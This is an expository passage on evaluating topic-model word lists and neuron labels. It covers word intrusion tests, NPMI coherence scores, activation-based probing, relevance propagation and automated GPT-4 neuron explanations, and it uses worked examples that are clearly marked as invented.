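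Some neural topic models have word weights that partly resemble a neuron's input weights. In *Topic Modeling with Wasserstein Autoencoders*, Nan, Ding and colleagues (2019) read each topic's top words from the weights of an autoencoder's output layer. Both kinds of weights can be negative, but the output weights describe how strongly a topic raises a word's probability in the reconstructed document, not how a word in the input affects the topic.

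### Finding the planted word

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues introduced the *word intrusion test* in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). For each topic, they took the five most probable words and added an intruder, a word with low probability in that topic but high probability in another. They shuffled the six words and asked people which one didn't belong. Because the intruder was probable in another topic, judges couldn't spot it just because it was rare.

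Most people quickly pick *apple* as the word that doesn't belong in *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, but they can only guess which word was planted in *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire*. Chang and colleagues call the fraction of judges who choose the planted word *model precision*. Guessing among six words would give a score of about 0.17.

To use the test on a neuron, we would need an intruder whose weight is close to zero in that neuron and large in another. Take the first five words of Glover's religion list and add *hockey*, the first word of his sports list:

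*atheists, hockey, batf, christians, windows, waco*

A judge could reasonably choose either *hockey* or *windows*. If three of eight judges chose *hockey*, four chose *windows* and one chose *batf*, the precision would be 3/8. If we instead added *hockey* to the words from DocNADE's space neuron (*shuttle, orbit, lunar, spacecraft, nasa*), all eight judges would probably find it.

Chang and colleagues ran the test on three topic models: LDA, an older model called pLSI, and the *correlated topic model* (CTM), which allows for topics that tend to occur together. They fitted each model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, using 50, 100 and 150 topics. Eight paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, judged each item.

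One *New York Times* topic had the top words *committee, legislation, proposal, republican* and *taxis*. Seven of the eight judges chose *taxis* as the intruder, although the model had included it in the topic. An author printing this list might have labeled the topic "legislation" and ignored *taxis*.

Before fitting the models, the researchers removed all proper nouns, because early versions of the test required too much general knowledge. The same step would remove *braves*, *leafs*, *waco* and *quadra* from the newsgroup lists, and with them much of the evidence for the labels. Precision also tended to be lower for lists whose words have many dictionary senses, such as *windows* and *drive* (a correlation of −0.24).

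#### Better predictions, worse topics

Researchers usually compared topic models by *held-out likelihood*, the probability a model assigns to documents outside its training data. CTM did best on this measure in most cases. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, its average log likelihood per word was −7.39, against −7.43 for LDA and −7.44 for pLSI. But CTM's topics did worst with the human judges, and LDA's did best in most cases. Across settings, precision tended to fall as likelihood rose.

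This agrees with what Lauly's group reported for neurons, where the networks that predicted documents better were harder to read. But CTM may have been at a disadvantage in the test. Chang and colleagues point out that if two topics are strongly correlated, an intruder from one may fit quite well in the other.

### Replacing the judges with a formula

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a score they could calculate. The most common *coherence score* uses *normalised pointwise mutual information* (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. For words i and j it is

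NPMI(i, j) = log[ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ] / −log P(i, j)

P(i) is the probability that word i occurs in a stretch of text, often ten words long, and P(i, j) is the probability that both i and j occur in it. Researchers estimate these probabilities from a large reference corpus such as Wikipedia. The result is 1 if the words only occur together and 0 if they occur independently, and it approaches −1 if they never occur together.

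Suppose *god* occurs in 2% of the stretches, *christ* in 1%, and both in 0.5%. If they were independent, they would occur together in only 0.02% of stretches, so they occur together 25 times as often as expected by chance. The natural logarithm of 25 is 3.22, and −log(0.005) is 5.30, which gives an NPMI of 0.61. If *windows* also occurs in 2% of stretches and occurs with *christ* in 0.02%, their NPMI is 0. A list of ten words has 45 pairs, and its coherence is the sum or average of the pairs' scores.

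The division corrects a bias towards rare words. *Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014) describes two lists that both received the top rating from people, one starting with *cell, hormone, insulin* and the other with *album, band, music*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lists scored 0.61 and 0.37 without the division, and 0.59 and 0.56 with it.

#### Agreement with people

Lau and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgements of the topics from Chang's study. They used people's precision in the intrusion test and also asked people to rate each list's coherence from 1 to 3. They then automated the intrusion test with a program that learned to pick out the planted word from how often the words occur together. The table gives correlations, first between the averages for whole topic models and then between scores for single lists.

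| Comparison | Corpus | Whole models | Single lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI and human ratings | News | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| | Wikipedia | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Automatic and human intrusion tests | News | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| | Wikipedia | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Human ratings and human intrusion test | News | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| | Wikipedia | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The correlations for whole models are high, but each comes from only nine models, and averaging over many topics hides errors on individual ones. Anyone labelling a neuron has a single list, so the last column is the relevant one. In that column, NPMI agreed with the average human rating slightly better than one person's rating agreed with everyone else's (about 0.63). People did better in the intrusion test. When Lau and colleagues split each list's judges into two groups, the groups' precisions had a correlation of about 0.75.

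The last two rows of the table show that even the two human tests often disagree about a single list. One intrusion item contained the words *business, company, corporation, cluster, loch, shareholder*. Raters gave the list without the intruder 0.94 out of 1 for coherence. In the intrusion test, only a quarter of the judges found the intruder, because they tended to choose *loch*, which was one of the topic's own words.

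Judges can also find the intruder in a list that raters score poorly. All the judges found it among *choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist*, but raters gave the list only 0.14. The intruder (presumably *unionist*) stood out even though the other words had no common theme, so a high intrusion score doesn't guarantee that a list has a topic.

#### Differences that people don't see

*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) looked at 40 papers that each presented a new neural topic model and claimed more coherent topics. None included a systematic human evaluation. They relied on automatic scores that earlier researchers had checked only on older kinds of model.

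The team then compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. At least 15 people judged each list. D-VAE clearly had the best NPMI scores, and LDA came second. The human results were mixed, with D-VAE ahead in the intrusion test and LDA ahead in the ratings. For single lists, the correlation between NPMI and human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task and the reference corpus.

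Hoyle and colleagues tested how often such scores mislead by repeatedly drawing two sets of 50 lists from their pool and treating them as the output of two models. When NPMI showed a significant difference between the sets, people's scores showed no meaningful difference 31% to 48% of the time. The figure was still 19% for the most reliable combination of score and reference corpus.

Automatic scores and people disagree partly because the scores favour specialised vocabulary. *Waterline, conning, turrets, boilers* and *amidships* occur together in articles about warships, so their list had a high NPMI, but people rated it only 1.93 out of 3. Judges said they knew most of the words in over 90% of cases for LDA and ETM, but only 70% for D-VAE. A neuron with large weights on rare words could produce the same disagreement.

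People can also miss a real category. Only 23% found the intruder in a list with *bedroom, bath, taxes, listed, kitchen* and *broker*, which comes from property advertisements in the *New York Times*. These words belong together because of the kind of document they appear in. *Shipping* might belong on Glover's computing list for the same reason.

#### Training on the score

In *Autoencoders for Document Understanding*, Goudarzvand, Gharibi and Lee use NPMI while training a network based on KATE. They score each hidden neuron by the NPMI of the words with the most positive weights, then switch off every neuron that scores below average. The remaining neurons compete to reconstruct the document. On 20 Newsgroups, a classifier that used the network's hidden neurons scored 0.71, against 0.70 for KATE.

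This applies coherence scores directly to neurons, but it makes those scores weaker as evidence. If training removes neurons with low NPMI, high NPMI in the finished network partly reflects that selection. Some neurons in any layer will also score below the average, unless all the scores are equal. The hidden neurons use tanh, so a neuron could have a clear topic among its negative weights and still be removed.

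Coherence scores also don't detect repetition across lists, because they treat each list separately. If all 20 neurons had the same excellent list, each would get an excellent score. Nan and colleagues therefore add a *topic uniqueness* score. Each word counts as 1 divided by the number of lists that contain it, and a list's score is the average over its words. On Glover's religion list, seven words appear nowhere else in his table and three appear on one other list, so the score is (7 + 3 × 0.5)/10, or 0.85. This covers only the three lists he printed, and the score could be lower with all 50.

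### One topic or two?

A reader who suspects that a neuron is polysemantic has to decide whether its word list contains one topic or several. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) tested people on this decision in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*. They fitted six kinds of topic model to 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals and recruited ten philosophy students as judges.

Five of the students did an intrusion test and agreed well, with a *kappa* of 0.69. Kappa measures agreement and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 if everyone always agrees. The other five students saw eight words at a time and judged whether they came from one topic or two. In half the items, four words came from each of two topics. These students' kappa was only 0.27, even though the researchers had printed four of the words in bold to help them (the words of one topic if there were two, or four random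 words if there was only one).

The test was deliberately hard, because the mixed items combined the most similar topics in each model. People would surely do better on lists that mix unrelated words, such as *modem* and *scripture*. But a neuron can also mix similar topics, such as motorcycles and cars, and the experiment suggests that judges would often disagree about whether to give it one label or two.

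The automatic coherence scores didn't predict people's accuracy in the intrusion test very well. Judges were least accurate on word lists from Top2Vec, at 69%, although it had the highest coherence of the six kinds of model. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence, and judges were most accurate on its lists, at 90%. They did slightly worse when the intruder was closer in meaning to the other words.

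Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Objectifying the Subjective*, found similar disagreement when they asked 36 people to label lists and explain their reasoning. Each person saw five lists of 25 words, drawn from research papers on language technology, US Senate speeches, or programmers' questions about software design. People often said both that a list's words had a connected meaning and that the list should be divided into subtopics, but they differed widely on whether to divide it.

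The explanations show that many people start from a few familiar or prominent words and fit the rest around them. One person labelled a list "Logical entailment" after its first two words and said that a different word at the top might have changed the label. Someone who had studied operating systems at university labelled a list about threads and locks "Operating Systems", while another person thought of databases. In 2024, judges connected a list from Senate speeches of 2015–2017 with the current war in Ukraine, although they knew when the speeches were made.

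Some of this disagreement is harmless. Operating systems and databases both use threads and locks, so either label could help someone find the right documents. Hingmire and colleagues argue that different labels don't necessarily make a list less interpretable. But a neuron's label is supposed to predict which texts activate the neuron, and these two labels predict different texts.

### Language models as judges

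A language model can rate thousands of lists cheaply, so it could label every neuron in a layer. Hingmire and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how closely the words in each of their 15 lists were related. Its ratings did not correlate significantly with people's judgments of any of ten qualities, including how connected the words were and how easy the list was to label. Its average ratings were all between 3.6 and 4.8 on a five-point scale, and most were exactly 4. Fifteen lists may be too few to detect a moderate correlation, and GPT-3.5-Turbo dates from 2023, so current models may do much better.

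*Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) compares automatic measures with one another and reports correlations between NPMI and a language model's coherence ratings of +0.55 on one corpus, +0.23 on a second and −0.34 on a third. The language model's ratings agreed better with its own results on the intrusion test, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.68. These correlations don't show which measure is closer to human judgement, but NPMI and the language model can't both be good substitutes for people on the third corpus.

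Two other studies compare language models with people on related tasks. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), language models rated themes drawn from text, and the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached a kappa of 0.44 with the human raters. In *ProxAnn* (2025), the task was to judge how well documents fit a category. In two cases where people agreed with each other but the language model diverged, its rank correlations with them were 0.48 and 0.58. Many of the differences in score were small, which is a reason not to judge a language model by a single correlation.

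None of these figures is for labels given to neurons. The 20 Newsgroups corpus has also been public since the 1990s, so language models have probably seen it, along with its group names, during training. A model that labels a neuron "religion" might therefore be recognising the dataset.

### Labelling a layer more carefully

People can find a name for almost any list, so a researcher needs to know how often judges would name lists that have no topic. Hoyle and colleagues' rating task included 16 artificial bad lists made from words that were common in other models' topics, and people gave these lists low scores. For a layer of neurons, a researcher could make such lists by combining one word from each of ten neurons. The fake lists would then use the same vocabulary as the real ones, so judges couldn't recognise them by unusual words.

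Suppose judges confidently name 60% of the real lists and 20% of the fake ones. If they name every readable list, and name unreadable lists as often as fake ones, then the readable share r satisfies r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.6. This gives r = 0.5, so about half the layer is readable, whereas the estimate without the fake lists would have been 60%.

Judges who see a clear theme also tend to excuse the words that don't fit, as they did with *loch*. An intrusion test makes it harder to excuse them because judges have to pick the word that fits worst. A simpler remedy is to have judges cross out every word that doesn't fit their label, and to report how many are left.

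The length of the list also matters. Chang and colleagues showed five words from each topic, Prouteau's team showed four, and Hingmire's team showed 25. Glover's sports list would have looked perfect if he had stopped at seven words. A label deserves more trust if judges choose it both from the top five words and from the top twenty. Shuffling the words would reduce the influence of the first ones but hide the ranking, so it would help to show some judges the ranked list and others the shuffled one.

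A judge who knows the twenty newsgroups has twenty labels in mind before seeing any list. Chen and Zaki, for example, printed KATE's neurons under the names of the groups they resembled. *Blind* judges, who don't know the group names, the purpose of the study or one another's answers, would be better. They still need to know the subject, since someone who has never heard of PGP or the Clipper chip won't see why the words on DocNADE's security list belong together. Hoyle and colleagues handle this by asking judges whether they know the words.

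Several judges should label each list, so that readers can see how much they agree. *ProxAnn* found that topics with low agreement tended to be too broad or to have several themes, so disagreement about a neuron's list may be a sign that the neuron is polysemantic. Hoyle calculated that comparing two models reliably takes at least 15 judges per list, and by that standard the eight in Chang's study were too few. With 15 judges per list, a layer of 50 neurons would need 750 labels.

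The paper should then include all 50 results, including those for neurons that nobody could name. Nan and colleagues note that most papers on topic models show only a small selection of topics, chosen so that they don't repeat one another.

### From lists to documents

Chang and colleagues also tested whether topics match the documents that a model assigns to them. In their *topic intrusion test*, a judge reads the title and opening of a document and sees four lists of eight words. Three are the topics to which the model gives the highest probability in that document, and the other is a topic with low probability. The judge has to pick the low-probability topic.

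The score depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Each judge's score is the logarithm of the intruder's share of the document divided by the chosen topic's share. In Chang and colleagues' example, the intruder's share is 5%. A judge who picks the intruder scores log(0.05/0.05) = 0. Picking a topic with a 15% share scores −1.1, and picking one with a 50% share scores −2.3. If six of eight judges were right and the other two made these mistakes, the average would be −0.43.

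Judges did well on the Wikipedia article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, and badly on the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce. CTM again generally did worse than the other two models.

The corresponding test for a neuron would show judges a posting with the labels of several strongly active neurons and one inactive neuron. This requires the neurons' activations, which a word list doesn't provide. A ReLU neuron's bias could be so negative that it outputs zero for every posting in the corpus, yet every judge could still label it "religion" and spot *hockey* planted in its word list, and the list's NPMI could still be very high.

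## Comparing the word list with the neuron's activations

*Activation-based probing* means running inputs through a network, recording a neuron's output for each, and inferring from the recordings what the neuron responds to. The recordings reflect everything that affects the output, including the bias, the activation function and the 1,990 weights that a ten-word list omits. They also make it obvious when a neuron never responds. The method requires documents, but running the newsgroup networks on them takes little computation. A layer of 50 neurons produces about 940,000 numbers for 18,786 postings, which an ordinary laptop can compute in seconds.

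### Reading the top postings

The simplest method is to sort the postings by the neuron's output, read the ten or twenty at the top, and look for something they have in common. To test a "religion" label, we would check whether those postings discuss religion. Because we see whole sentences, we can also tell whether *rangers* refers to a baseball team or to the police.

Feucht and Bau trace this approach to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 searched for the artificial input of a fixed size that produces the highest output. For a neuron connected directly to words, no search is needed because the best input is proportional to the neuron's weights. A top-word list therefore summarises the neuron's ideal document. No real document could match it, because it would contain negative amounts of words with negative weights, such as *modem*.

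Real top postings also favour the words with the largest weights. Suppose the invented five-word neuron is applied to 11,314 postings with the document frequencies given earlier. Its ten top postings would almost certainly all contain *scripture*, but only about 8% of all the postings that activate it would. Most of the other activating postings contain just *god* and *people* and barely activate it. The word list and the top postings would both suggest "religion", but neither describes the typical posting that activates the neuron. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because postings reach the top by containing words with large weights.

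### Comparing averages across newsgroups

The group names make it possible to use all the postings. This table gives invented outputs for a ReLU neuron with the label "religion".

| Newsgroup | Postings | Share that activate the neuron | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *soc.religion.christian* | 1,000 | 60% | 0.90 |
| *talk.religion.misc* | 1,000 | 45% | 0.60 |
| *alt.atheism* | 1,000 | 45% | 0.60 |
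| *comp.os.ms-windows.misc* | 1,000 | 30% | 0.28 |
| *talk.politics.guns* | 1,000 | 10% | 0.16 |
| The other 15 groups | 15,000 | 4% | 0.05 |

The average is 0.70 for the three religion groups and 0.07 for the other 17. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) describes a method called Probeless, which scores a neuron by the difference between its average activation on a concept and on a random comparison set. With the other 17 groups as the comparison, the difference here is 0.63. But it would be 6.3 if we multiplied the neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten, which needn't change what the network computes. Dividing by the sum of the two averages removes this problem:

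selectivity = (μ_in − μ_out) / (μ_in + μ_out) = 0.63 / 0.77 = 0.82

A selectivity of 0 means that the neuron responds equally to religion and everything else, and 1 means that it responds only to religion.

Despite the high score of 0.82, the neuron is active on only half of the religious postings, so the label has a *recall* (the share of religious postings that activate the neuron) of 50%. The neuron is also active on 1,000 of the 17,000 other postings. These make up two in five of the postings that activate it, so the label's *precision* (the share of activating postings that are religious) is 60%. Another common measure, *intersection over union*, divides the number of postings that are religious and activate the neuron by the number that meet either condition. Here it is 1,500/4,000, or 0.375.

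These figures depend on what counts as active. In the image studies that Feucht and Bau describe, researchers counted only the top 1% of activations as active. For 20,000 postings, that would leave 200. If all 200 were religious, precision would be 100%, but recall would be under 7%.

The average for the other 17 groups also hides the Windows group, where the neuron's average is four times as high. Measured against that group alone, the selectivity is only 0.43. Printing all twenty averages would show readers that the neuron may have a second topic.

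This selectivity formula doesn't work for tanh neurons, whose averages can be negative. For those, we could use the probability that a random religious posting has a higher activation than a random posting from another group. A value of 0.5 means no selectivity, and a value near 0 means the neuron responds to religion in the negative direction.

### Training a classifier on the activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a category from activations. With one neuron as its input, it does little more than choose a threshold. If it labels every posting that activates our neuron religious and the rest non-religious, it is right for 17,500 of the 20,000 postings, or 87.5%, but labeling every posting non-religious would be right 85% of the time. A better measure averages the accuracy on religious postings (50%) with the accuracy on the others (94%). This gives 72%, compared with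 50% for guessing.

A probe that uses all 50 neurons could detect religion perfectly even in a rotated layer where no neuron has a topic of its own, so its accuracy doesn't show that any single neuron represents religion. Feucht and Bau describe *sparse probing*, a method from Wes Gurnee and others that limits the probe to k neurons. If the best single neuron does almost as well as the whole layer, there is a good case for calling that neuron the religion neuron. If the probe needs ten neurons, religion is probably represented across several of them.

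Probes and group averages can test only categories somebody has thought of. Feucht and Bau give the example of text in capital letters. A small language model might have one neuron for it, while a larger one might have separate neurons for acronyms, constants in Python code and people shouting online. A probe for capitals would match each of those neurons only partly.

### Which words produced the activation?

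Activations show that a neuron responds to a posting but not which words cause the response. Each word in the posting adds its weight times its input to the neuron's sum. If a word like *church* tends to occur with *god* but has a weight of zero, it adds nothing to the sum.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) extends this calculation to networks with several layers. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, were the first to apply it to text. The method starts with one output and divides it among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to their contributions. It then divides each neuron's share in the same way, until it reaches the input words. For neuron j with n inputs, the share of input i is

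Rᵢ = Rⱼ × (xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ/n) / Σₖ(xₖwₖⱼ + bⱼ/n)

The full formula also has a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. Rⱼ is the amount to divide, so the shares always add up to Rⱼ.

*What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) compares LRP with *sensitivity analysis*, which squares the slope of the output with respect to each input. For a linear bag-of-words classifier, a word's relevance is its weight times its input, plus an equal share of the bias, and its sensitivity is the square of its weight. This table shows both for the invented five-word neuron and the posting with *christ*, *god* and *people*.

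| Word | Sensitivity | Weight × input | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *scripture* (absent) | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |
| *christ* | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.17 |
| *modem* (absent) | 1.44 | 0 | 0 |
| *god* | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| *people* | 0.09 | 0.3 | −0.03 |

The relevances add up to the activation of 1.6, apart from rounding. Adding *people* to a posting raises the sum, so its relevance is negative only because of the convention of dividing the bias equally. Ranking words by sensitivity gives the same order as ranking them by absolute weight, so Glover's lists are in effect a sensitivity analysis of each neuron's weighted sum.

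Arras and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 20 Newsgroups with a vocabulary of 70,631 words. The two methods gave the same top word in 50.9% of postings, the same top two in 23.1%, and the same top four in only 1.6%. These figures are for the classifier's outputs, not for hidden neurons, but the arithmetic is the same. A ranking by weight can therefore be a poor guide to which words matter in a particular posting.

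Averaging each word's contribution over the postings that activate a neuron gives another word list. For the five-word neuron, the averages are 0.65 for *god*, 0.26 for *people*, 0.24 for *christ* and 0.16 for *scripture*. *Scripture* has the largest weight but contributes the least of these four words.

Contribution lists can still contain words that have little to do with the topic. Arras and colleagues ranked words by their highest relevance in any test posting, and the list for *sci.space* included *pat*, *henry* and *nicho*. About 79% of the occurrences of *henry* in the training data were in that group. *She* was on the list for *sci.med* because one posting used it 18 times. LRP correctly shows that the classifier relies on these words.

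Arras and colleagues tested the rankings by deleting words from postings and classifying the postings again with convolutional networks, which read short runs of words in order. Accuracy fell faster when they deleted the words with the highest relevance than when they deleted those with the highest sensitivity or words chosen at random.

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to the hidden features of text classifiers. They made a word cloud for each feature from the phrases that activated it, asked ten people which category each cloud suited, and switched off features that seemed irrelevant or harmful. These clouds differ from lists of highest-weight words because their phrases come from real texts and depend on how strongly each phrase activated the feature.

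### Bible citations and hardware buses

Zhong and colleagues label neurons from their activations on 20 Newsgroups. They convert each posting into a vector with an existing language model and train a sparse autoencoder with 128 neurons, 32 of which are active for each posting. GPT-5.2 then reads postings that activate a neuron and writes a label. The table shows some of these labels next to word lists from the bag-of-words networks.

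| Subject | Words with large weights | Label from activations (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | *jesus, atheism, christianity, christ* (DocNADE) | Bible citations with book, chapter and verse |
| Computing | *windows, pc, modem, scsi* (Glover) | PC hardware bus standards, such as EISA and VLB |
| Security | *encryption, escrow, pgp, crypto* (DocNADE) | The Clipper chip and key escrow |
| Waco | *waco, batf* (on Glover's religion list) | The Waco siege in a political discussion |

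The labels from activations are much more specific. From the label "Bible citations", a reader can predict that a posting with "John 1:1" will activate the neuron and that a general argument about faith may not. A reader could not tell these apart from any ten-word list, because *john* and *matthew* are also the names of people who post. Other labels refer to smileys, question marks and a mark that shows where someone has cut a quotation. A bag-of-words network usually receives none of these, because researchers remove punctuation before training.

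The neurons in the table come from different networks, so the table can't show which kind of label is more accurate. The autoencoder's neurons also have no word weights to list. Glover, Lauly's group, and Chen and Zaki published word lists but not the same neurons' activations by newsgroup. Someone may have studied the same bag-of-words neurons with both methods, but we can't tell from these papers how often the two methods disagree.

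The specific labels can also be unreliable. Zhong and colleagues used the same trained autoencoder in all their experiments, yet some neurons have different labels in different tables. Neuron 9 is labeled as the phrase "same problem" in one table and as first-person reports of computer or printer faults in another. Neuron 23 is labeled as either sarcasm and insults or smileys. Both of its labels might be partly right if it responds to informal quarrels, which can contain all of these. Still, the changes show that GPT-5.2's labels can be more specific than the evidence supports.

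#### Testing labels on new sentences

Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, examined a layer of 64 ReLU neurons in a network that sorts news stories into four categories. For each neuron, they collected the stories that reached at least 80% of its maximum activation and those that reached at most 20%. They turned words typical of the high group but not the low group into labels such as "software, code, internet", then tested the labels on new text.

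They dropped 11 neurons that never responded or had no usable label. For each of the other 53, GPT-4 wrote 20 sentences that fitted the label and 20 that didn't. A neuron passed the test if at least 80% of the fitting sentences activated it strongly. With half of the sentences, 31 neurons passed, but only 25 of those passed again with the other half. Some had probably passed the first time by luck, which is a good reason to repeat the test with fresh text.

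A label can pass without being specific to a neuron. Seven of the 25 neurons had the same three words, *Iraq*, *Baghdad* and *Gaza Strip*, in their labels. One neuron with the label "company, institution" responded strongly to 80% of the sentences that fit it, but also to 40% of the others.

### One neuron, three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that the sentences that activate a neuron most can suggest a clear but wrong label for it. BERT is a language model from Google that can represent a sentence as 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. They ran sentences from four sources through the model and read the ten that activated each neuron most.

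Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher who had only one of these datasets would have had good reason to be confident in a wrong label.

Two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. Both also found patterns in 82% of the sets from random directions, which combine all 768 numbers with random weights. Finding a theme in a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is special. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

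Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens partly because each source covers a narrow range of language, and BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers. The sentences at the far end of any direction therefore tend to resemble one another. A few unusual sentences also appear repeatedly. The most unusual 1% of Quora questions made up 48% of the top examples from that source, but excluding them didn't remove the illusion.

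To cover the full range of activations, the researchers then divided each source's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single source, but for only 1.9% in all four sources. The word *god* met the test in all four for 76 of the 768 neurons, so even a reliable link with *god* wouldn't be enough to identify one neuron as the religion neuron.

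A bag-of-words neuron may be less vulnerable, because its sum depends directly on the words. But 20 Newsgroups is also a narrow source, and one long discussion could supply all ten top postings. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reduces this risk for language models by checking that a neuron's top examples come from at least two kinds of text. For newsgroups, we could take only one posting from each discussion and each author, and repeat the test on a different archive.

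### Automatic descriptions and their scores

Reading examples for every neuron in a language model would take people far too long. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work for GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

1. Run 50,000 texts through the model and keep the 20 that activate a neuron most.
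2. Ask GPT-4 for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and some text, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token.
4. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A vague or wrong explanation usually gets a low score because it leads to bad predictions. Researchers rarely test topic labels for bag-of-words neurons this way, but it would be easy to do. For example, a judge could read the label "religion" and predict the neuron's activation on 100 postings.

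Most of the scores were poor. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, gives an average correlation of 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activation. In its summary of the work, OpenAI reports more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, about 0.3% of the total, and describes most of these as "not very interesting". Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models.

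Bills and colleagues also tried simpler predictors. One was a table of the neuron's average activation for each token. Another used token weights, which makes it the closest counterpart to a top-word list. These comparisons are useful because a token table ignores context. If it predicts a neuron as well as a written explanation does, the neuron may respond to particular words rather than a broader idea.

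*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations by checking whether each neuron activates on all texts that refer to the concept in its explanation and on no others. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates.

#### Beyond the top examples

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites work showing that people can manipulate explanations that depend only on the highest activations. It instead describes a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, to try to cover the neuron's whole activation range. Earlier human evaluations asked people only whether an explanation fitted the top examples, but Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) also use inputs with lower activations.

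Testing only the top examples favours overly broad labels. "Written in English" fits every top posting of a religion neuron, but also nearly all the postings that don't activate it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) puts ratings of top inputs, intersection over union and correlation into one framework, which makes such differences easier to see. If all 20,000 postings in the invented religion neuron example are in English, the broad label's intersection over union is 2,500/20,000, or 0.125, compared with 0.375 for "religion".

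Researchers have also changed which examples they give the explaining model. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a method that stores a feature's 1,000 highest activations and draws 15 examples from them at random. These examples are more varied than the top 15, but they still leave out weak activations.

*NeuronScope* (2026) addresses neurons with several meanings. It breaks the description of a neuron's activations into simple conditions that a test could disprove, groups similar conditions, and refines a separate explanation for each group. A neuron that responds to both Christianity and Windows could then get two accurate labels. A single label would omit one topic or be too general to predict anything.

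### When the list and the activations disagree

| Approach | What it needs | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-word list | Input weights | Which words would change the sum most | The bias, the other weights and how often the words occur |
| Top postings | The network and documents | Whole texts, including themes nobody expected | Weaker responses, and which words caused the activation |
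| Averages by newsgroup | The network, documents and group names | How strongly the neuron favours known subjects | Subjects without a group of their own |
| Classifier on activations | The same, with separate test documents | Whether one neuron or several can identify a subject | Other subjects that activate the neuron |
| Contributions | Weights and documents | Which words produced the sum in each posting | Whether those words have anything to do with the subject |

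If the word list suggests religion but the neuron responds no more to religious postings than to others, the label "religion" is wrong, because a label should predict which texts activate the neuron. Each word's contribution to the activation will usually explain the mismatch. The religious words may be too rare to matter, or hundreds of words with small weights may together have a larger effect.

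Conversely, a neuron's list might be a jumble of surnames and university names even though the neuron responds almost only to posts from *soc.religion.christian*. Removing headers and signatures and rerunning the network would test whether the neuron responds to the subject or to the people who post. If the selectivity disappears, "regular contributors to the Christian group" is a better label than "Christianity".

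When only one word seems out of place, the first thing to check is the sign of its weight. If *windows* has a large negative weight in a ReLU neuron, Windows postings should rarely activate the neuron, so the word list and the activations are consistent. If the weight is positive and Windows postings do activate the neuron, it has a second topic. If they don't activate it despite the positive weight, other words in the postings may cancel the effect of *windows*, or *windows* alone may not be enough to overcome the bias.

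## Testing weight readings in language models

A neuron inside a language model has input weights for positions in a vector, not for words such as *scripture* or *modem*. The model converts each token into a vector, and each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) examines a 16-layer model whose vectors contain 1,024 numbers, so each neuron has 1,024 input weights. Sorting them would give a list of vector positions, such as "position 612", which a reader can't interpret.

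### Getting the words back

*Vocabulary projection* turns such weights into a word list. A language model already has a vector for every token in its vocabulary, so we can multiply the neuron's weights by all of them:

z = wU

Here w is the neuron's weight vector, U is a matrix with one column per token, and z contains one score per token. This table shows the calculation for a neuron with weights 2 and −1 in an invented model whose vectors have two numbers.

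| Word | Word's vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *god* | (1.0, 0.2) | 2.0 − 0.2 | 1.8 |
| *christ* | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.8 − 0.1 | 1.7 |
| *floppy* | (0.0, 0.9) | 0.0 − 0.9 | −0.9 |
| *modem* | (−0.2, 1.0) | −0.4 − 1.0 | −1.4 |

Each score is what the neuron's weighted sum would be, without the bias, if its input were exactly that word's vector. In a real model the input never matches that vector exactly, because earlier layers have added information from the surrounding text and most models also rescale the vector before it reaches the neuron.

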